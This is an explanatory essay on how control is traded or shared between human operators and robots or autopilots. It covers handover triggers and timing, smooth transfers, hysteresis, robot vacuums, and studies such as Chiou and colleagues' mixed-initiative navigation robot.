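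A robot can hand over control by asking for help only if it recognises that it needs help and someone is available to give it. A robot vacuum that drags a spilled drink across the carpet will not ask for help if none of its sensors can detect liquid, because its controller receives no signal that anything is wrong.

Handover can instead happen at a fixed phase of the task. Stroppa, Selvaggio and colleagues (2021) mention earlier systems in which the operator steers an arm towards an object and the arm grasps it autonomously once it is close. An operator who knows the phases can anticipate this kind of handover, but not a handover that depends on a hidden calculation. The arm can still take over at a bad moment if the operator brought it close only to look at the object.

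The fourth kind of trigger is a measured limit. *Shared control between pilots and autopilots* (2020) proposes a quantity called "capacity for maneuver", which reflects how close an actuator is to the end of its range. An actuator is a device such as the motor that moves a control surface on a wing. In a hypothetical example, if a surface can move 25 degrees and the autopilot is using 22, only 3 remain. In one of the paper's two designs, the pilot takes control from the autopilot when this capacity falls below a threshold.

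A high threshold brings in the pilot for disturbances that the autopilot could have handled, but a low one may leave the pilot with an aircraft that has almost no control movement left. The paper reports smooth and resilient performance in experiments with people at the controls. It treats the pilot as better at recognising an anomaly and the automation as quicker to respond, which is a reason to hand over while the pilot still has time to act.

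### The steps of a handover

A computer can change g in a fraction of a second, but a person needs longer to get ready to use the control. The handover has five steps: detect, notify, orient, act and confirm.

Suppose a robot arm is moving along a shelf and a box is in its way. The handover begins when the camera detects the box and the planner fails to find a path around it. The robot then has to notify the operator. In Chiou and colleagues' system, whenever the software switches modes, it plays an aircraft engine-failure alarm, announces the new mode in a synthetic voice, and displays a notice on the screen. These signals are hard to miss, but the operator cannot tell from them why control has changed.

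To get oriented, the operator has to look at the video, locate the arm and the box, and work out what the arm was trying to do. In *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (1997) argue that person and machine must exchange information about the machine's status, goals, beliefs and intentions, where a "belief" is an entry in the robot's record of the world. Their interface for a simulated space-station robot shows the list of pending tasks to an operator who wants to perform only certain steps. An operator in full manual control also sees the latest changes to the robot's record.

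The operator then acts, for instance by steering the arm above the box. Confirmation shows that the operator has control and that the arm is responding as they expect. Without this step, an operator who misheard the alarm may wait for the robot to move while the robot waits for a command.

The time these steps take determines how early the robot has to give its warning. Suppose the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and warns the operator when it is 0.5 metres from the box. It will reach the box in 2 seconds. If the operator needs 4 seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the joystick, the arm must stop by itself, because it would otherwise travel 1 metre, twice the distance available.

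If the operator takes T seconds to respond, an arm moving at speed v needs a warning distance of at least v · T, plus the distance needed for the response to take effect. A designer who cannot extend the camera's range beyond 0.5 metres could halve the speed to 0.125 metres per second, which leaves exactly 4 seconds and no reserve. The designer could also keep the original speed and add automatic braking. If the arm slows by 0.5 metres per second every second, it needs about 6 cm to stop, so it can continue for 1.75 seconds after the warning and stop just short of the box. The operator takes control about 2 seconds after the arm stops.

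T varies between people and situations, as research on takeover times in driving shows, so a design based on an average operator will fail for slower ones. Kortenkamp and colleagues propose that the robot tell the person it needs them and then wait safely until they are ready. This removes the deadline when standing still is safe. A robot arm at a shelf can usually wait, but an aircraft in flight can't, so a pilot needs to receive control before the situation becomes urgent.

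### Giving control back to the robot

A handover from the operator to the robot needs the same care, although robots don't get distracted. Kortenkamp and colleagues say the main difficulty is that the robot's record of the world and the task is out of date. The operator may forget to secure a fastener that the next step relies on, or put a tool down at a slightly different angle from the one in the robot's plan. If the robot resumes from its old record, it may pull on an unfastened part.

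Their solution keeps the robot's monitoring active while the person has control. The software separates the skills that move the robot from those that detect events, so it can turn off the movement skills and leave the detection skills running. The robot can then check off steps as the person completes them. If its usual sensor no longer helps, it can use another. For example, if a device's electrical control has failed and the person has to turn it on at a manual switch, the robot can use a camera to watch the switch.

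The paper illustrates this with a robot on the simulated station that must pick up a light with its left arm. The operator takes control of the grasp but moves the right arm by mistake and picks up a fire extinguisher. The software is monitoring for a grasp by the left arm, so it does not count the step as complete. The operator notices, grasps the light with the left arm and gives control back. Because the operator could have moved any of the arms, the robot also scans the others and records that the right one is holding the extinguisher. It can then put the extinguisher away when the operator asks for an empty arm.

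The robot saves time by checking only what the operator's actions are likely to have changed. This works when the designer has anticipated the side effects. If the operator knocked a tool loose behind the robot, a scan of the arms would not reveal it. Kortenkamp and colleagues therefore recommend periodic checks of the surroundings and a way for the operator to report changes the robot cannot sense.

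The paper describes a system in the early stages of implementation and offers demonstrations and design requirements but no user trial. One requirement came from a mode in which the software asks before every basic action whether the person or the robot should perform it. This gives the person a say at every step, but answering repeatedly becomes tedious, so the paper recommends letting the person approve a group of actions at once. Larger groups reduce interruptions but mean that work continues for longer without a decision from the person.

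### Smooth transfers

Even if both parties are ready, the command to the motors can change suddenly when g flips. Suppose the robot is moving a full jar at 0.20 metres per second and the operator takes control with the joystick centred. The commanded speed drops to zero at once, and the jar spills.

The jump can be worse if the position of a handle sets the position of the gripper. If the robot has moved the gripper 10 cm to the right while the handle stayed still, the gripper will lurch 10 cm to the left as soon as the operator receives control. The controller can prevent this by recording both positions at the handover and adding the handle's later movements to the gripper's recorded position.

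Another remedy is to change g gradually. If it rises from 0 to 1 over half a second, the arm with the jar slows evenly and travels another 5 cm before it stops. During that half second, both commands contribute to the motion, so the system briefly uses simultaneous control and the averaging failure can return. A gradual transfer also delays an operator who has taken control because the arm is about to hit something. A designer can smooth ordinary transfers but let a stop command take effect immediately.

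Engineers call a transfer without such a jolt "bumpless". In *Shared control between pilots and autopilots*, the capacity for manoeuvre helps to achieve this by giving pilot and autopilot a common measure of how much room for action is left. The pilot needs this information as well as a smooth change in the motor command, because an aircraft near the limits of its controls requires different handling from one with plenty of movement in reserve.

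### Preventing rapid switching

A trigger based on a single threshold can make control flip back and forth. Suppose the robot takes control when its confidence is above 0.50 and gives it up when confidence falls below 0.50. Readings of 0.49, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.52 would produce three handovers, although the situation has hardly changed.

Engineers prevent this with a margin between two thresholds, a technique called hysteresis. The robot might take control only above 0.60 and give it up only below 0.40. Between the two values, whoever has control keeps it:

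- g becomes 0 if confidence rises above 0.60.
- g becomes 1 if confidence falls below 0.40.
- g stays as it was otherwise.

The four readings now cause no handover. A wider margin prevents more unnecessary switches, but it also leaves a poorly performing robot in control for longer.

Requiring a signal to persist has a similar effect. *Wearable Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Integrated Hand Intentions Decoding in Dynamic Teleoperation* (2026) describes a robot hand that opens or closes according to the operator's gestures. The software acts on a change of gesture only after predicting the same gesture in three consecutive time windows. If each window had an independent 10% chance of the same wrong prediction, the chance of three in a row would be 0.1%. The real benefit is probably smaller because errors tend to cluster, as when a badly placed sensor affects every window. The system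 uses this rule for grasping commands, but the rule could also govern a handover.

A designer can also set a minimum time between switches, though it should not apply in the same way to both parties. A two-second delay before the robot may take control again can protect the operator from interruptions, but the same delay on the operator's button could prevent them from correcting the robot in time.

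### A person and a robot vacuum

A robot vacuum uses a much simpler form of exchanged control, and the person may witness little of the job. As an illustration, suppose the owner of a five-room flat spends 1 minute carrying the vacuum to each room, where it cleans for 20 minutes. The owner acts for 5 of the 105 minutes, or just under 5%.

For the other 100 minutes, the owner may be watching the vacuum, listening from the next room or out shopping. Exchanged control allows all three. The owner still has some oversight of the result, because they can inspect a room when they collect the vacuum. If it missed a corner, they can put it back to clean there, but they can't undo a stain it has spread across the carpet.

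If the owner returns only at the end of each room and the vacuum gets stuck at a random moment, it will wait an average of 10 minutes for help. Three checks per room, after 5, 10 and 15 minutes, would reduce the average to 2.5 minutes. If each check takes 15 seconds, all fifteen checks add less than 4 minutes to the owner's work. The owner would still be free for about 96 of the 105 minutes. If the owner used that time to look after other robots, several of them could need help at once, a familiar problem in remote operation.

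The 5 minutes also leave out the work people do before the vacuum starts, such as picking up cables and moving chairs. This preparation affects where the vacuum can go and can determine whether it finishes the room, but it does not count towards shared autonomy because it happens before runtime.

*Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* examined this kind of work with robot vacuums and lawnmowers. It used interviews, tours of people's household technology and the placement of robots in homes, with 24 participants in private households. Its three themes were work routines, the physical environment, and interaction together with "breakdown intervention", which means stepping in when the robot fails. The last theme is evidence that owners still help operate a supposedly automatic appliance. A qualitative study of this size can describe how people step in, but it is a poor basis for estimating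 how often a vacuum needs rescuing.

Owners may also give a robot more or less attention as they get used to it. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave Roomba vacuums to 30 households and followed them for six months, with 149 home visits. They chose six months because researchers knew that novelty affects how people use technology but knew little about what happens to domestic robots once it wears off. Observing only the first week could overstate how closely owners supervise a robot if they enjoy watching a new machine and later leave it alone. Even this unusually long study averaged only about five visits per household, so most of the cleaning took place without a researcher present.

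Some commercial floor scrubbers divide the work differently. A worker drives the machine along a route, which it records and later repeats without a driver. The worker and the machine still take turns, but the worker's turn comes before many runs instead of between rooms. In Kim and colleagues' taxonomy, a robot has low "non-deterministic autonomy" if people specify its behaviour in detail before it runs, so a scrubber that follows a recorded path would score low even if it works at night with nobody nearby.

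The worker can therefore strongly influence the scrubber's path in advance but cannot control the scrubber while it runs tonight. If someone leaves a pallet in an aisle after the lesson, the recording doesn't cover it. The scrubber has to detect the pallet and stop, find a way around it or request help. A good demonstration leaves fewer decisions for runtime, but those that remain are the ones the worker did not foresee.

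### A robot that takes control after reading a gesture

With a robot arm, the turns can be much shorter. *A System for Traded Control Teleoperation of Manipulation Tasks using Intent Prediction* (Oh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which the operator reaches towards an object on a screen and mimes grasping it. A hand tracker records the movement, and software predicts which of three objects the operator wants and whether to grasp it from the top or from the right. The robot then takes control and plans and performs the grasp.

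Exchanged control avoids the problems of direct teleoperation by hand. The human arm and the robot arm have different shapes and joints, so copying the hand's movements would not produce fluid motion. The hand tracker is also inconsistent, and people reaching for an object that is not there close their hands in widely different places. Classifying the movement as "the middle object, from above" is easier than measuring exactly where the gripper should go.

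The operator never steers the robot in this system. On their turn, they select a goal with a gesture, which makes the arrangement close to supervisory control. Oh and colleagues say the operator keeps authority by choosing the order in which to pick up the objects. That authority applies before each handover and does not by itself let the operator stop a grasp in progress.

They compared two moments for the handover. In "early" mode, the robot ignored the first 300 time steps of the gesture, then began planning as soon as it had predicted the same object for 80 consecutive steps. In "late" mode, it waited until the gesture was complete. The tests used a simulated robot and three kinds of simulated users. One replayed recorded human gestures, another added random noise to them, and a third shifted each whole gesture by a random amount to imitate an error in perceiving distance. The developers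 had trained the prediction software on 350 gestures from two people.

Picking up three objects took 33.2 seconds on average in early mode and 38.6 seconds in late mode. The early robot chose the right object 88% of the time and the right grasp direction 93% of the time, compared with 94% and 98% for the late robot.

Whether the earlier handover is worthwhile depends on how long a mistake takes to correct. A difference of 6 percentage points over three objects means about 0.18 extra wrong choices per run. If the reported times exclude putting a wrong object back, corrections longer than about 30 seconds each would cancel out the 5.4 seconds saved. For the unaltered gestures alone, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, which lowers that threshold to about 17 seconds.

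These estimates are rough. They average 12 runs of three objects each, so the gap between 97% and 86% is only about four grasps. The gestures were also replayed recordings, which could not change in response to the robot. A real person who saw the arm heading for the wrong object might hesitate, gesture again or try to stop it. The experiment shows that a robot can save time by acting on a prediction before the gesture ends, but it did not test how people would correct a wrong prediction.

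### Switching between driving and autonomous navigation

Chiou and colleagues tested exchanged control with real operators, on a mobile robot for disaster response. They note that workers at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 used robots purely by teleoperation because people did not trust the autonomous capabilities that the robots had. An operator in such a situation may be tired and have other work to do, so the researchers wanted software that could switch control when the operator didn't.

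Their software measures how well the robot is progressing. A planner that knows the map, but not any unexpected obstacles, calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The error e is this ideal speed minus the actual speed, and the software smooths it with a running average:

E_new = 0.06 · e + 0.94 · E_old.

The first version of the software switched control whenever the average error, E, exceeded 0.07 metres per second, whoever was driving. The researchers chose the settings by replaying drives from an earlier experiment and looking for values that reproduced the operators' own switches. The robot's acceleration limits cap the error at 0.1 metres per second. If the error jumps from zero to that maximum and stays there, E crosses the threshold after 20 updates, while a single bad reading raises E by only 0.006 metres per second.

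Despite the smoothing, the first version switched far too often in a pilot test. Chiou and colleagues replaced it with a fuzzy controller, which sorts the error into overlapping small, medium and large ranges. It switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, because an operator backing out of a corner makes no progress towards the goal but is probably already dealing with the problem.

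In the first full experiment, 16 people guided a simulated robot through an arena and back. Artificial sensor noise made autonomous navigation worse in one area, and in another the operators had to compare pairs of three-dimensional shapes on cards while the robot was moving. Each person completed one trial in which both the operator and the software could switch control and one in which only the software could. Chiou and colleagues compared these trials with the same people's results from seven months earlier, when only the operators could switch.

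The second experiment used a real robot in offices and a corridor at the University of Birmingham. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, searched for hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. They also had to mark their finds on a floor plan. A box that was missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces disturbed the laser sensor. This time the comparison included teleoperation but left out the condition in which only the software could switch.

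| | Only the operator switches | Both can switch | Only the software switches | Teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: time (seconds) | 418.5 | 374.2 | 392.3 | – |
| Simulation: workload score | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 | – |
| Simulation: switches per trial | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 | – |
| Real robot: time (seconds) | 327.9 | 349.5 | – | 366.3 |
| Real robot: workload score | 25.9 | 29.9 | – | 38.9 |
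| Real robot: switches per trial | 9.1 | 15.1 | – | none |

In the simulation, people finished fastest when both they and the software could switch control, and they reported less workload than when they had to make every switch themselves. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because everyone did the operator-only trials first. The comparison between the other two conditions is fairer, since participants did them in varying order. Letting both switch was about 18 seconds faster than letting only the software switch, but people found the task slightly harder.

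That lower workload is a mixed result for human oversight. One participant said of the software that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". Such a system should give this relief to someone with another urgent job, but the remark also describes an operator who has stopped checking whether the robot is taking the right action.

When both the operator and the software could switch control, the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per trial, and none for four of the 16 participants. People who switched often in the earlier experiment also did so in this one. When only the software could switch, about three switches per trial were enough, so many of the operators' switches were probably unnecessary for performance. Some operators may simply have preferred to drive.

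On the real robot, by contrast, people who controlled the switching themselves were about 38 seconds faster than with teleoperation, a statistically significant difference. When the software could also switch, the average time was between those two and did not differ significantly from either.

Chiou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a conflict for control. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or took a wide path through the narrowed doorway. The software still had the centre of the office as its goal, so it detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomous navigation. The operators then switched back to finish what they were doing. They said they generally trusted the software, but that it could be intrusive and kept them from driving freely.

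The software made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches in these trials, and participants took longer when it made more of them. The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already having trouble. With 12 participants, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The rise in total switches and the operators' comments make the conflict a plausible cause of at least some of the delay.

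A pause after each switch did not solve the problem. The software reset its running average and could not switch again for a couple of seconds, which would be enough to suppress a brief sensor fluctuation. But an operator reading a sign may need longer, and their disagreement with the software persists when the pause ends. A wider margin between thresholds would have the same weakness, because the error stays large while the operator pursues a goal that the software doesn't have.

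Chiou and colleagues propose software that recognises when the operator has changed the goal, explains the reason for a switch, and negotiates the handover. An operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could then refuse the handover, while the software could insist on it in a critical situation. Letting the software insist brings back the original problem in a more serious form, because it may misjudge which situations are critical.

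## Cases that the two-way division does not settle

The timing test that Kim and colleagues use works well for the shelf-picking arm and the carried vacuum. It is less clear when turns are very short, because it does not define how long "the same time" lasts, or when one party decides and the other moves, because it does not define what counts as acting.

### Control that switches ten times a second

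Suppose a controller switches between the operator and the robot every tenth of a second. On a literal reading this is exchanged control, because the motors follow only one of them at any instant, but the gripper's path suggests simultaneous control. If a post is again 40 cm ahead, and the operator steers left and the robot steers right, each at 6 cm per second, the gripper moves 6 mm to one side during one turn and 6 mm back during the next. It never gets more than 6 mm from the centre line, so it hits the post just as it would under equal blending.

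Turns of unequal length act like unequal weights. If the operator has control for 75 milliseconds and the robot for the next 25, the average command over each cycle is 0.75 · u_human + 0.25 · u_robot, the same command that blending gives with a = 0.25.

This is simultaneous control, because the turns are too short for either party to use as turns. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and by then the robot's turn is over. If control changed hands every ten seconds instead, the operator could watch the robot's turn, judge it and prepare for the next one, so this would be exchanged control. There is no sharp boundary between these rates. For turns of about a second, a designer would have to test whether operators respond to individual turns or only to the overall drift of the arm.

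Abbink and colleagues make a related distinction between "gating", in which a signal from one party lets the other take control, and "fusion", in which both inputs contribute directly to the final command. They count only fusion as shared control. But gating at a high enough rate produces almost the same motion as fusion, so their distinction also needs a time scale.

### An operator who positions the gripper while the robot orients it

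An operator can move the gripper towards a bottle while the robot turns the gripper to the right angle for grasping. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* calls such arrangements "parallel schemes" and lists them separately from switching and blending. In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) use an older term, "partitioning", for dividing a task into subtasks, and treat it as one type of sharing.

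This is simultaneous control, because both parties act throughout the same grasp and neither has to stop for the other. However, only one party ever controls each variable. In the blending formula, the robot's weight is 0 for the gripper's three directions of movement and 1 for its three axes of rotation. The averaging failure cannot occur, because no variable receives two commands. But the operator cannot control the gripper's angle. If the robot tilts an open jar, the operator can move the jar but cannot straighten it.

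The operator and the robot can still interfere with each other when one controls position and the other controls orientation. Suppose the gripper holds a bottle whose mouth is 20 cm from the wrist, and the operator's joystick sets the position of the wrist. If the robot turns the wrist by 30 degrees, the mouth of the bottle moves about 10 cm even though the operator has not touched the joystick. If the joystick sets the position of the mouth instead, the same turn moves the wrist about 10 cm, perhaps into a nearby shelf. A description of such a system should therefore state which point the operator controls.

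### An operator who names a goal while the robot moves

If an operator says "the box" and the arm then fetches it, the two have clearly taken turns. The case is harder to classify if the operator says "no, the jar" while the arm is moving. Both are then acting at the same time, but the operator contributes only the aim of the motion.

Flemisch and colleagues discuss a similar case in which two people carry a table while a third walks alongside giving directions such as "turn around". The carriers share control of the table, while the third person influences it at a higher level. Flemisch and colleagues would accept the term "shared control" for spoken guidance only if the writer explains the broader use. They regard supervisory control as a special form of traded control.

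The levels come from a scheme that Abbink and colleagues apply to driving. A driver picks a destination (the strategic level), decides to change lanes (tactical) and keeps a distance from the car in front (operational), while muscles or motors carry out the commands (execution). At each level, human and robot can share control or trade it. A person who gives a robot a goal and leaves the lower-level work to it is trading control between levels.

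Naming a goal is exchanged control, even if the operator speaks while the arm moves, because the operator alone chooses the object and the robot alone produces the motion. This is still true if the operator names a new object every twenty seconds. Control becomes simultaneous when the goals are so small and frequent that the operator is steering by voice. For example, an operator who says "left a bit" twice a second is correcting the arm's path at the same level as the robot.

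### An operator who watches with a hand on the stop button

Abbink and colleagues describe a surgical example, the ROBODOC system for joint replacement. Before the operation, the surgeon uses scans to choose the implant and its position. The robot then mills the bone to shape by itself while the surgeon monitors it and can abort.

For control to be shared, Flemisch and colleagues require at least that human and machine respond together, meaning that both act on the system. Someone who only perceives and thinks, and takes control if something looks dangerous, is cooperating with the machine without sharing control of it. The surgeon at the stop button is therefore in exchanged control, though the surgeon may never intervene. Stopping the robot also gives the surgeon much less control than an ordinary takeover, in which the operator's command replaces the robot's. A stop replaces the robot's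 command with zero, so the surgeon can end the cut but cannot redirect it.

The verdict reverses if the button is replaced by a switch that someone must hold down for the robot to move. The operator then acts the whole time, and the motion depends on that action at every instant. The switch works like the joystick of the shelf-picking arm, but with only two speeds. The difference matters most when the operator's attention lapses and their hand slips, because the robot stops when the switch is released but carries on if nobody presses a stop button.

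In the RIO system, another robot for orthopaedic surgery, the roles are nearly reversed. The surgeon moves the cutting arm by hand and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned region. For most of the cut, the surgeon alone controls the motion, but Abbink and colleagues classify the system as haptic shared control. The label is reasonable for the operation as a whole, because at the boundary the robot's force adds to the surgeon's without replacing it.

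### A robot that proposes an action and waits for approval

A robot that asks "Shall I take the jar?" and waits for an answer uses exchanged control, because the question and the reply are turns and neither party moves the arm during the wait. But "exchanged" also describes a robot that takes the jar without asking, and whether the robot asks first would matter to an operator.

*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) models this difference. One party proposes an action and the other evaluates it. When the robot gives advice, the human carries out the action if they accept it and otherwise chooses their own. When the robot requests authorization, it carries out the action if the human accepts and hands over control if the human refuses. If the interaction breaks down, for instance because the human is not paying attention, a recovery routine takes over.

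They illustrate the model with invented numbers for a choice between three bridges. The human gives future rewards only a fifth of their weight and, if left alone, picks a safe bridge worth 16.6. The robot gives future rewards almost full weight and picks a different bridge, worth about 120 to it. The remaining bridge has a cost at first and a large reward later, and Shekhar and colleagues value it at about 132 if the robot recommends it and the human accepts. If the human refuses, they take the safe bridge. With an acceptance probability p, advice is worth

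132 · p + 16.6 · (1 − p),

which exceeds 120 only if p is at least about 0.90.

The threshold depends heavily on how one values the bridges. The figure of 120 uses the robot's rewards, while 16.6 uses the human's rewards and short horizon. Valuing all three bridges by the human's rewards and the robot's long horizon makes the robot's choice worth about 85, the safe bridge 23 and the recommended one still 132. Advice then beats full autonomy if the human accepts it more than about 57% of the time. Anyone using such a calculation to decide whether a robot should ask first has to choose whose rewards to use.

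Shekhar and colleagues also ran the model in a simulated grid with three bridges, where a formula stood in for the human. At one position, the simulated human accepted the same advice 56% of the time at the lowest level of attention and 92% at a high level. The example shows how an arrangement can keep the same label while the human's part in the decision changes a great deal, but the difference follows from how they built the formula and is not evidence about people.

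None of this requires a third category beside simultaneous and exchanged control. Shekhar and colleagues say their distinction concerns representation, not expressiveness. A Markov decision process, the standard model in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what comes next, can already include the human's answer in those probabilities. Their model represents the answer explicitly so that a designer can change it separately. Similarly, exchanged control covers a robot that waits for approval, provided the description also states who makes the decision.

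A description of a shared-control system should state what the robot does if the user does not respond. Abbink and colleagues discuss a brain-controlled wheelchair that must announce a manoeuvre early enough for the user to overrule it. Both this wheelchair and a robot that needs approval take turns with their users, but if the user is inattentive, the wheelchair goes ahead with the manoeuvre while the other robot stays where it is.

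### A stricter test than timing

Besides the timing condition, the stricter definition from Abbink and colleagues requires the human and robot to work on one task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances.

Both tests exclude warnings and decision-support systems, as long as "acting" in the timing test means moving the machine.

Stability augmentation, in which a computer makes rapid corrections to keep a high-performance car or aircraft steady, is a disputed case. The pilot and computer act on the aircraft at the same time, so control is simultaneous if judged by timing. Abbink and colleagues exclude it when the corrections are faster than a person could make, because the pilot could not do that part of the job if the computer failed. The exclusion helps in judging oversight, since a right to take over is of little use if no human can do the work.

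The condition is hard to apply consistently, though. The definition includes exoskeletons and robotic prostheses, which help people beyond their physical limits, and some users could not do the task alone in any circumstances open to them. Abbink and colleagues also describe experimental robots for operating on a beating heart. The instrument follows the heartbeat automatically, so the surgeon can work on an image in which the heart appears still. Without such a robot, the surgical team must steady the heart with mechanical or vacuum stabilisers, which suggests that surgeons cannot follow the beat by hand. The condition that excludes the aircraft seems to exclude this robot too, yet Abbink and colleagues call it a form of shared control.

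The shelf-picking arm meets the criteria. The operator and robot work on the same pick at once, and under ideal circumstances either could do it alone, the robot at a preset speed or the operator more slowly by teleoperation.

The arm meets the definition but can still break the same paper's first design rule, which requires each party to perceive directly how the other is shaping its intent, without waiting to see what the machine does. With an ordinary joystick, the operator discovers the robot's path only when the arm moves along it. A motorised joystick that pushed back could reveal a disagreement sooner. The timing test is better for sorting systems because it can classify the aircraft and the heart robot. The stricter test is then useful for showing something separate, whether the human could carry on alone.

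### Kim and colleagues' own examples

In their taxonomy, Kim and colleagues use the robot vacuum as an example of full operational autonomy and also, when its owner carries it between rooms, of exchanged control. These classifications are compatible if the first applies to cleaning one room and the second to cleaning the whole flat. But Kim and colleagues define runtime as the period in which the robot is operational, and do not specify whether a vacuum is operational while being carried. If each room counts as a separate run, the carrying happens between runs, and there is no shared autonomy.

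It is also debatable whether carrying a robot means controlling it. For Flemisch and colleagues, having control means influencing a situation so that it develops towards one's preferences, and they say that a person carrying a small table controls its movement. By that standard, the owner controls where the vacuum is, but the same would be true of any object they carried. They then replace one of the table's two carriers with a plain wagon, which only helps with the load. Flemisch and colleagues speak of shared control once the wagon can sense obstacles and try to avoid them.

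Like the table, a vacuum being carried contributes nothing to its own movement. Carrying it counts as control of the robot's behaviour only because it determines where the robot will clean next. An owner who sets the vacuum down in the kitchen to clean there has used a turn, at the level of choosing the task. Lifting it out of the way to open a cupboard and then putting it back is much the same physical action, but it does not use a turn. Kim and colleagues' example therefore works because the owner chooses which room to clean.

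Kim and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Brooks and Szafir, *Balanced information gathering and goal-oriented actions in shared autonomy*, for exchanged control, in which only one party acts at a time. In the same paragraph they cite it for cooperation as a "blend" of user and robot involvement, and their summary table quotes its phrase "joint control". One system could contain both arrangements, but they do not explain which part of the work each citation refers to, so the citations do not show which category the system belongs to.

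Other citations also suggest that Kim and colleagues used "blend" loosely. The same group includes a 2021 paper on mixed-initiative robots by Chiou and others, whose 2019 robot switched control instead of averaging commands. The taxonomy also cites one of its three sources for simultaneous control as an example of a robot that recovers from errors through operator intervention, which sounds more like a takeover. These problems do not undermine the definitions, but they make it risky to use the taxonomy as an index of which published systems belong to which type, especially as Kim and colleagues do not report how many of their 49 papers on shared autonomy used each type.

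### Robots that use both arrangements at once

Two robots at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) combine simultaneous and exchanged control by design. EDAN is a wheelchair with a robot arm for people with motor impairments, who control it with a joystick or electrical signals from their muscles, and Rollin' Justin is a humanoid. *Toward Seamless Transitions Between Shared Control and Supervised Autonomy in Robotic Assistance* (Bustamante, Quere and colleagues, 2021) describes software that lets a user start a task, press a button to have the robot finish it, and press again to take back control.

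The software divides each task into phases. For each phase, a template converts three input numbers into useful movements of the robot's hand. At the start of pouring, the three numbers move the bottle through space. Later, two of them rotate the bottle and the third raises or lowers it, while the template limits the tilt to prevent spills. In symbols,

H_t = φ_s(x_t, H_{t−1}),

where H is the position and orientation of the hand, s is the current phase, x is the three-number input and φ_s is the template's rule for that phase.

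When the user supplies x, the user and the template shape the motion together, which is simultaneous control. When the user presses the button, a module called the automaton generates the three numbers in x instead, and the software ignores the user's input. The button therefore exchanges control of the input, but control during the user's turn is still simultaneous. In some phases, the template also blocks the user's input while the robot orients itself, so a user can briefly lose control without ever pressing the button.

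Nesting lets the automaton start at once without making a new plan, because the template keeps track of the phase no matter who supplies the input. Bustamante and colleagues argue that this avoids the problem Kortenkamp and colleagues described, in which the robot's record goes out of date while a person has control. The argument holds for events that the template monitors, such as the distance between bottle and mug, but not for obstacles unrelated to the task, which the software could not yet avoid.

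In the developers' trials, the automaton succeeded at pouring 44 times out of 45 on EDAN and 14 times out of 15 on Rollin' Justin. It opened a drawer in all 15 attempts. Every trial switched to the automaton at the start, so the success rates do not measure what happens when a user hands over halfway through. Bustamante and colleagues left user studies for later work. They found that pouring often failed from starting positions outside the tested area, because the arm could not move freely enough or would have collided with the robot itself. If a user steers the arm into a position where this happens and then presses the button, the robot cannot finish the task.

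Cars can nest sharing and trading in another way. In a scheme that Flemisch and colleagues describe, the driver has about 80% of the control in one mode and about 20% in another, and the car has the rest. Switching modes trades these shares while both the driver and the car continue to act. Classifying the whole car as either shared or traded control would therefore leave out part of the arrangement.

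### Three facts that make a classification definite

A classification is unambiguous once it specifies the time scale, the variable under control and the level of decision. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, shows why all three are necessary. Abbink and colleagues classify it as traded control, whereas Flemisch and colleagues say that human and machine share the driving task when one steers and the other manages the speed.

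Both descriptions are correct. Over one minute on a clear motorway, the car alone controls the speed and the driver alone controls the steering, so control is simultaneous for the car's motion as a whole but not for its speed. Over an hour in heavy traffic, the driver may have to brake and switch the system back on many times, so control of the speed is exchanged. Speed and following distance also involve different levels of decision. The driver chooses the distance with a button, even while the car does all the accelerating and braking.

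## Whether acting together keeps the operator aware

The main oversight argument for simultaneous control is that an operator who works alongside the robot will catch failures that a supervisor would miss. It assumes that people lose situation awareness when they only monitor a machine, that they retain it when they keep acting, and that being aware of what the machine is doing lets them correct its failures in time.

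Researchers have tested these claims mostly on drivers. The 2022 article by de Winter and colleagues grew out of a debate they had held in front of students over about ten years. Abbink argues that driver and car should share control, de Winter argues that they should trade it, and Petermeijer looks for common ground. To keep the dispute clear, the article limits "sharing" to haptic shared control of the wheel or pedals. Petermeijer says both debaters could be accused of cherry-picking, so their evidence calls for some caution.

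### Do people who monitor lose awareness?

De Winter begins with six pitfalls of automation, all of which he relates to traded control. One is losing awareness of the surroundings or of the mode, meaning which functions are switched on. For example, a driver who wrongly thinks lane-keeping is active may let the car drift. Another is an unbalanced workload, in which the supervisor has almost nothing to do for hours and then faces an emergency.

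Supervisors may also lose their manual skills, a loss researchers call deskilling. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people practised keeping a model plane on target and then stopped for one or two years. When they resumed, they performed worse for about 15 minutes before recovering. Evidence that automation causes such losses is thin. One simulator study found that short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups flew different aircraft.

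The remaining pitfalls concern how people use automation. Misuse means relying on it more than its performance justifies, often through complacency, while disuse means leaving it off when it would help. Behavioural adaptation means using a safety gain to get some other benefit, such as speed, as when crews sailed faster after ships acquired radar in the mid-twentieth century.

There is good evidence that supervisors can become complacent. In an experiment that de Winter and colleagues cite, drivers braked later when taking over from automation that was 100% reliable than when taking over from automation that was 50% reliable or when driving manually. Even de Winter, who defends traded control, accepts that some drivers in simulators fail to take back control in time. He cites a 2019 review by Zhang and colleagues of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a car that lets them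 do other things until they are needed.

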